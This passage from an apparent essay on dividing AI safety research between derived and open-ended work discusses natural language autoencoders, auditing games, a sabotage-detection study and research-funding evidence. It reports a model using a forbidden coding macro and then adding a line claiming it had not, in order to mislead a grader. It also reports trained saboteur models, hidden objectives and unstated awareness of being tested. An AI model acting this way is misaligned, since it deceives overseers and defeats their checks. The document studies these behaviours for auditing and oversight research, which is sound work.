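This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could invent a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting point. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

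The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the description mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the rest of the description to match, then rebuilt the activation from both versions and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. In a more convincing test, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not mention any particular number.

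The descriptions are often wrong about details. One description of a text about a carrot and a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. This kind of invention, called confabulation, did not become rarer with training. Descriptions of the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions at several neighbouring words. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but the claims auditors most want, about what the model believes, are harder to check.

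The method was still useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a Russian speaker, in one example before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model had used a macro (a kind of coding shortcut) after being told not to, and had added a line to its code saying it had not. According to the description, this line was a way to mislead the grader, a purpose the model had not mentioned in its answer.

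### Measuring awareness that the model does not mention

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had another model decide whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), at least one did in 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned the test, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

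One flagged token out of 50 is enough for a response to count, so even rare mistakes could add up. If each token independently had a 0.35% chance of a false alarm, 16% of responses would be flagged even with no awareness. The low rate in real conversations makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for most of the result. The tests and the conversations differ in other ways too, but the researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every one, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

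These checks support comparisons between tests better than they support any particular percentage. In the blackmail test, the model often mentioned its suspicions, but the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it. The randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the relevant passage, and even the words right next to it gave no sign of awareness. A low score therefore can't show that a model believes a situation is real.

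Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the hidden-objective game under harder conditions. They trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text, without the invented documents, and gave them to an AI auditor. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the NLA, and in less than 3% when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not help. It had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them.

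The NLA had two advantages that an auditor might not have in practice. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some knowledge of the invented study. This is realistic for a developer, who can copy its own model. But the researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and someone looking for an unknown objective would not know which layer to choose. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

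SAEs are still useful alongside NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on everything a model does in training would take far too much compute. SAEs and probes need much less. Anthropic also used SAE features to check some of the NLA's claims, including in the case of the wrong sum.

Safety cases do not seem to have prompted this method either. Greenblatt and another safety researcher, Fabien Roger, had independently written a proposal for something similar in 2023, before the main templates came out. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs to be useful in audits and tested them on an auditing task, so this was not curiosity-driven research the way Olshausen and Field's work on vision was.

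### How safety arguments made room for these tools

UK AISI included interpretability in its 2024 outline of safety cases before anyone knew how well it would work in an audit. The outline, published a few months after the SAE work on Claude 3 Sonnet, has a diagram showing two possible uses. A developer could use interpretability only to detect misalignment, or to remove it as well. To rely on interpretability for detection, the developer would need evidence that the detector is accurate. UK AISI suggested that this evidence could come from a red team, a group that tries to defeat the method. It also planned to work with Apollo Research on tests based on interpretability.

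The hidden-objective game provides roughly this kind of evidence because it can measure how often a tool works. The outline correctly identified what was missing and left the choice of tool open. NLAs later beat SAEs at the same game, so a template that had required SAEs by name would have been out of date by then.

Audits now support claims in real safety arguments. Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage cited its audits of new models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, as evidence that they were unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit would catch a model that did. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditor who did not know which were which identified all five correctly within two hours.

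This is good evidence about saboteurs that don't try to hide, the only kind in the experiment. It is not evidence for interpretability, because the auditor relied on about 2,100 test conversations per model and an AI agent's summary. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur, and the auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. As Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge, a saboteur that recognised the test could have behaved well throughout. Tools that look inside the model are most needed in that situation, but nobody has shown that they would work reliably there.

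A simple calculation shows how much reassurance an audit can provide when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, that an audit would find one 15% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

Ten independent audits would lower it to about 2%, but ten audits with the same tools would not be independent. If the NLA reads the wrong layer, or the SAE has no feature for the objective, every audit will miss the objective for the same reason. The calculation also somewhat understates the NLA's usefulness, because winning the game required identifying the underlying objective, while a developer might well be alarmed by a few of the strange habits it caused.

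## Dividing effort between derived and open-ended research

Auditors of frontier models now use several tools that were not requirements in any earlier written safety argument. As with the examples of Newton and Darwin, these cases alone don't show that funders should let researchers follow their interests. A funder would first need to know how many similar projects produced nothing.

Suppose a tool like the SAE is worth 100 times the cost of an average project. The return on open-ended research then depends on how many projects researchers had to try to get one such tool, which they can't infer from the tool alone. If they had to try 20, every pound they spent returned £5. If they had to try 500, every pound returned 20p.

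Failed open-ended projects are hard to count because people seldom write up ideas that didn't work. Failures are easier to see when researchers work from a published list, since an unsolved problem such as obfuscated arguments stays on AISI's list. Judging the two kinds of research by their best-known results therefore favours the open-ended kind.

### What studies of research funding have found

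In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out what kind of research had been useful. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the final report, covers 20 weapons systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each one, a team of specialists looked for science and technology that its predecessor had not used. They traced each advance back to the point where somebody had the idea and tested it. They called each of these points an event and documented 710 of them.

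*Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in the journal *Science*, is probably the best historical evidence in favour of backward chaining. It classed about 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem, accounted for only about 0.3%, or two events. In 61% of cases the researchers' objective was to meet a specific system's requirements, and more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Only 10% of the innovations had existed when engineers designed the older equipment 10 to 20 years earlier.

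The study had serious weaknesses, some of which its own report points out. The teams looked only at work done since the Second World War. Directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so much of it would have fallen outside the period. The teams also counted every event equally, although the transistor mattered far more than most of the others. They found 100 to 150 contributions for most systems but documented an average of only 36. The Department of Defense said the study had not examined the role of basic science, and its report called it doubtful that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing quantum theory.

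The US National Science Foundation, which funds much basic research, responded with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. Researchers at the IIT Research Institute traced the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back 50 years or more. Of the 341 events they identified, about 70% were research with no practical mission, 20% were research with one, and 10% were development. The research with no mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, further back than Hindsight's teams had looked.

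The share of earlier work credited to open-ended research can depend heavily on how far back a team looks. Suppose a new system rests on 80 pieces of earlier research. Half came from work on practical problems, spread evenly over the previous 20 years. The other half came from open-ended research with no practical problem in mind, spread evenly between 10 and 50 years ago. A team that looks back 20 years will find all 40 of the practical pieces but only 10 of the others, and will report that open-ended research supplied 20% of the total. A team that looks back 50 years will find all 80 pieces and report 50%.

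Dictionary learning gives the same kind of split result, depending on how far back one looks. Its history in the five years before the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes researchers who wanted to understand models partly to make them safe. Going back 30 years adds Olshausen and Field, who were studying vision.

TRACES had weaknesses too. It covered only five innovations, which were not chosen at random, and its researchers had to decide what had motivated scientists decades earlier. Both studies started from successes and worked backwards, so neither could show how often either kind of research fails. Each also reached a conclusion that suited the agency that funded it, which may be relevant.

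Later economists avoided some of these problems by starting with the grants. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, followed more than 365,000 grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health over 27 years. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% led to a paper that a later patent cited. Basic grants were about as likely as applied ones to produce work that a patent cited. This method includes the grants that failed, at least if the funder wanted a patent. But a patent can cite a paper that its inventor did not need, and a grant that led to no patent may still have saved lives.

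Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, tested whether NIH funding causes companies to patent more. NIH committees rank the applications they review, and NIH's institutes mostly fund the best-ranked ones until the money runs out. Whether an application is funded can therefore depend partly on which other applications the same committee reviewed. The economists used this luck to compare research areas that had received more or less money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million led to between two and three additional patents by companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

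A funder who scored each project only against its stated purpose would have missed about half of those benefits. Anyone who judges AI safety research by one line in a safety argument risks the same mistake. The finding is weaker evidence for open-ended research, because NIH organises most of its institutes around diseases or parts of the body, so research with a purpose also produced unexpected benefits.

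*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) came closer to testing the effect of freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for several years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its investigators produced many more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, but also more papers that did unusually badly. However, the institute picks people it expects to do well, and matching them with others on past achievements may not fully correct for that.

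None of these studies settles how AI safety researchers should divide their effort. Backward chaining starts from an argument about a future system, so its results are harder to test than a weapons engineer's usually were in 1955. Few safety benefits lead to patents, so the NIH method would be hard to apply to safety research. But the studies do give funders good reason to doubt anyone who says that only one kind of research is useful.

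### A model with diminishing returns

A simple model can show how the best division depends on what a funder believes. Let x be the share of effort that goes to open-ended research, so that 1 − x goes to research derived from safety arguments. People tend to do the most promising projects first, so each kind of research should bring in less and less for each extra unit of effort. One formula with this property is

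V = a√(1 − x) + b√x

where a is the value that derived research would produce with all the effort, and b is the value that open-ended research would produce with all of it. The square roots mean that four times the effort produces twice the value.

The total is highest when a little more effort would be equally useful in either place:

a / (2√(1 − x)) = b / (2√x)

Rearranging and squaring gives

x / (1 − x) = (b/a)²

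If open-ended research is worth half as much as derived research, the right-hand side is 1/4. Open-ended research should then get one unit of effort for every four that go to derived research, or a fifth of the total.

| Value of open-ended research relative to derived (b/a) | Best open-ended share | Gain over doing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/4 | 6% | 3% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.5% |

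The total changes little near the best share. With b/a at 1/2, any share between 10% and 35% produces a total within 1.5% of the maximum, so a funder who can't decide between 15% and 25% can choose either.

The recommendation to do at least some open-ended research is less of a discovery than it looks, because it follows from the square roots. They make the first small amount of any research extremely productive, so the model can never recommend none. If the square roots are replaced with some other power p between 0 and 1, the rule becomes

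x / (1 − x) = (b/a)^(1/(1 − p))

With b/a still at 1/2, the best open-ended share falls from 20% to about 6% when p is 0.75, and to about 0.1% when p is 0.9. So 20% is right only if good projects run out fairly quickly. AISI thinks its existing list could occupy ten times as many theorists, which suggests that good derived projects may run out slowly. That would favour a smaller open-ended share. But AISI was estimating how many people could work on the problems, not how much each extra person would achieve.

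Uncertainty about b does not change the answer by itself. The formula multiplies a and b by numbers that depend only on x and adds the results, so for a given x the expected total depends only on the averages of a and b. A funder who thinks b is equally likely to be zero or as large as a should make the same choice as one who is sure it is half of a. However, the chance to learn from the first few years and then change the share can justify extra exploration.

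The model leaves out several other things:

- **The two kinds of research help each other.** Anthropic used SAEs to study evaluation awareness, a question that a safety argument would also have raised. If open-ended research makes derived research more productive, its share should be larger.
- **Researchers are not interchangeable.** Someone who does excellent work on a problem they chose may do mediocre work on one from a list.
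- **Results can arrive too late.** A discovery that would help greatly in 20 years is worth little to a developer who must decide about a model this year.
- **Nobody controls the whole field.** The best share applies to all the research together, so each funder should look at what the others are doing.

How other funders divide their money can make a large difference. Suppose the best open-ended share for the field is 20%, and one funder controls a tenth of the money. If the others put 30% of their money into open-ended research, that alone exceeds the target, and this funder should add nothing. If they put in 15%, this funder should spend about two-thirds of its money on open-ended research.

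### Ways to combine the two

The most direct way to protect open-ended research is to reserve part of a fund for it, but this will work only if reviewers judge that part by different standards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed every application for the first Alignment Project grants on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They then helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, the step that Richard Ngo thinks steers people away from important science. A reserve that followed the same rules would probably fund the same projects.

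Having different reviewers may matter more than having a reserve. In a sample of important scientific contributions that did not come from recognised experts, Hindsight's investigators found that the researcher had commonly disagreed with colleagues about the best approach, moved elsewhere and found new funding. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field should have several sources of money. If each of three independent committees has an 80% chance of rejecting a good but unusual idea, all three will reject it only about 51% of the time. This benefit disappears if the committees think alike, and having three committees also gives bad ideas more chances to be funded.

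A funder could also derive projects from several rival safety arguments. The earlier calculation with two projects showed that work that is second best under one argument can be the best choice when nobody knows which argument developers will use. Sketching another argument takes much less work than doing the research derived from it. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes something like this within one organisation. The institute's control team sketches arguments about restraining a model that may be hostile, and works out how they would have to change for more capable models. Its alignment team sketches arguments that a model is honest.

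Rival sketches will share blind spots if the same small group writes them, so a funder should commission at least one from people who doubt the usual approach. Someone who doubts that debate works, for example, might base a sketch on what a developer leaves out of the training data.

Sketches also need regular revision, because even experts misjudge what they are missing. In at least three of the weapons programmes that Hindsight covered, development began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates of the events showed that it was not. About 41% of the events for the Lance missile and about 60% for Minuteman II came after development had started. Those engineers had a definite design to work from, so a researcher who sketches a safety argument for an AI system that does not exist yet will probably overlook more.

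A small permanent team that looks for defeaters, or reasons why current safety arguments could fail, might find some of what a sketch misses. AISI already does part of this. Its autonomous systems team uses STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. The team then uses safety case sketches to ask which future abilities would defeat today's controls, and builds tests for those abilities. One such ability is misbehaving so rarely that a test of ordinary size would miss it.

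A standing team would still need to show that its searches work. Its funder could ask an outsider to plant ten flaws in a copy of a safety case. If the team found eight of them, a later search that finds nothing would be more reassuring than if the team had found only two. Like a blinded audit, this test can include only flaws that somebody has already thought of, so it measures how carefully the team searches better than it measures the team's ability to think of new flaws. Searching also wouldn't supply the tools needed to study the problems the team finds.

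### Exploring for two weeks or for two months

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has the most detailed advice on how to explore without wasting too much time. The team suggests starting in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks worth studying from several points of view and not only under one theory of how AI will go well. Such a setting usually resembles future systems in some important way. The team prefers settings that few people have explored. For example, it thinks a researcher can more easily have a large effect by studying models that reason at length than by studying SAEs.

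Within that setting, the researcher follows their curiosity for a fixed time, stopping every few days to ask what they have learned. DeepMind's team aims for signs of progress within two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task on which the discovery makes a difference, and may choose the task after seeing the results. If they don't find one, the team recommends at most one fixed-length extension. Anyone who explores several times without finding a result that holds up should consider moving to more focused projects. The team often recommends a compromise, especially to newer researchers, in which the researcher chooses a tentative task at the start and can replace it after a few days.

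How well a time limit works depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in ten is good and pursuing an idea to the end takes 26 weeks. A researcher who finishes every idea completes two a year and averages 0.2 successes. A second researcher drops any idea that has shown no promise after two weeks, and bad ideas look promising 10% of the time. The table shows the second researcher's average successes per year.

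| Chance that a good idea looks promising after two weeks | Successes per year with the time limit |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 |
| 18% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.06 |

With these invented numbers, the time limit helps unless more than four in five good ideas start slowly. The limit probably would not have stopped early work on SAEs, since Cunningham and colleagues could train one in less than an hour, but it probably would stop work on a mathematical theory of learning. DeepMind's team accepts that some kinds of research, such as designing new network architectures, need more time.

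DeepMind's advice on choosing a setting might have ruled out more of the past work on dictionary learning than its time limit would have. The team does not count toy models or very small language models as robustly useful settings, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It asks researchers who want to study them for an especially convincing goal and proxy task. Elhage and colleagues worked on toy networks, and Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. Both groups had a goal, but it is much less clear what proxy task they could have named. However, the advice is for researchers in late 2025, who could start with tools that did not exist in 2022.

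Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely. It starts with an interesting question or a strange behaviour, then tries features, probes, steering and other methods until it understands what is happening. According to DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's researchers want to test their ideas on a task every few weeks, so the two groups disagree mainly about when to check an idea.

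Lindsey's team has done well with this method, as its month or two of exploring the "Assistant" character showed. But DeepMind's researchers singled the team out because it had been unusually successful, and nobody has counted the teams that worked the same way and found nothing. If good judgement and early access to new models explain the team's success, as DeepMind's researchers plausibly suggest, a funder should give long periods of freedom to a few people with strong records and shorter periods to everyone else. This resembles the Howard Hughes approach and, like it, puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no record to show.

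### Where the Alignment Project's money went

AISI is known for backward chaining, and its Alignment Project is a practical test of whether it also funds other kinds of research. The answer matters because the project opened in July 2025 with more money than Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put that spending at about $12 million.

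The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. AISI's announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the funded projects, but does not give the number of projects or amount of funding for each.

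The announcement describes three projects, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. The last column compares each project with the debate sketch.

| Project | What the researchers want to find out | Link to the debate sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Whether one component can propose hypotheses while another, with little agency of its own, checks them | Shares the concern with honesty but uses a different design |
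| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Which incentives, rules and limits on memory would keep deployed AI systems safe | No direct link |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | How to predict which solution training will settle on | Could help with the claim about reaching an equilibrium |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | No direct link, though a good theory could help with many arguments |
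| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Van Roy and Johari) | What data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Could help with the claims that rely on human judgement |

By this reading, two of the five could help fill a gap in the sketch, one pursues a similar aim by another route, and two lie mostly outside it. These descriptions are short, AISI picked three of the five to illustrate the range of the fund, and five out of 60 is too few to estimate what share of the money went to work outside the sketches. However, the five are enough to show that AISI did not restrict the fund to problems it had derived from the sketches.

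The project on precision optimisation also shows how derived and open-ended research can be combined. AISI needs a reason to believe that training will reach the outcome the theory of debate predicts. Researchers can state that need precisely in a sketch, but the idea for meeting it came from people who knew a different field. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and G. Bruno De Luca developed a training method called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution.

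A project can lie outside a sketch without being open-ended. All five projects have a stated connection to safety, which AISI asked for when selecting them. They are closer to use-inspired basic research than to research driven by a scientist's private curiosity. UK AISI says successful applicants could also get support from an expert on its alignment team. This should help outsiders see how their work bears on safety, but it may also steer them towards problems that AISI already finds interesting.

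The call for proposals may have had a similar effect. UK AISI warned applicants that it had described some areas in more detail than others, largely because its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on them, and that the level of detail did not indicate importance. Many of the detailed alignment questions were about debate and related methods. Applicants may still have favored the detailed areas, because well-specified problems are easier to write proposals about. On UK AISI's website, two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, describe its approach as a search for provable guarantees, which fits the debate sketch better than it fits research on economic incentives.

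AISI expects its own alignment research to move beyond mathematical guarantees as it finds promising alternatives, and the grants may help it find some. The fund could also produce better evidence about research funding. AISI could record now which projects it derived from a sketch, then check all the projects in five years, including those that failed, to see which had influenced a real safety argument or a developer's practice. The 41 shortlisted proposals that did not get money would make a useful comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues made a similar comparison using luck in NIH rankings. With 101 proposals, AISI's study could detect only large differences.

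### The case for a small open-ended share

The strongest reason to keep the share for open-ended research small is that time may be short. When the Alignment Project opened, Transformer quoted Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, as saying that alignment research was not progressing fast enough to match the pace of AI development. A funder can account for this in the model by multiplying a and b by the chance that each kind of research produces results in time. Suppose the two kinds would eventually be equally valuable, but derived research has a 60% chance of arriving in time and open-ended research has a 20% chance. Then b/a is 1/3, and the best share is 10%.

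Hindsight's figures suggest that such a gap is realistic, since some undirected research took more than twice as long to reach a weapon as directed research did. But even the nine years that directed research took is a long time in AI, so the figures support derived research less than they first appear to. Software can move faster. Less than three years passed between the first report on SAEs for language models and the audit of Sonnet 4.5, although the underlying mathematics was already more than 25 years old.

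A short deadline counts against starting a new branch of mathematics, but much less against spending two weeks looking for odd behaviour in a new model. Researchers found emergent misalignment through that sort of exploration, and others could start working on it immediately. A funder with a short deadline should therefore cut slow open-ended research before quick exploration, and might also cut derived projects that depend on theorems unlikely to be proved soon.

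Another reason to give open-ended research a small share is that, according to the DeepMind team, researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. AISI similarly worries that researchers drift to problems with theoretical appeal. If both are right, researchers will do open-ended work without being encouraged to, and a funder can spend its money on the dull problems that nobody picks up.

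This argument depends on the current mix of research, which neither group has measured. It would also weaken if many funders followed the advice, since each would be relying on others to pay for exploration. Someone could roughly measure the mix by randomly sampling a few hundred recent safety papers and checking whether each names the claim or task it was meant to support. It would be worth asking their authors too.
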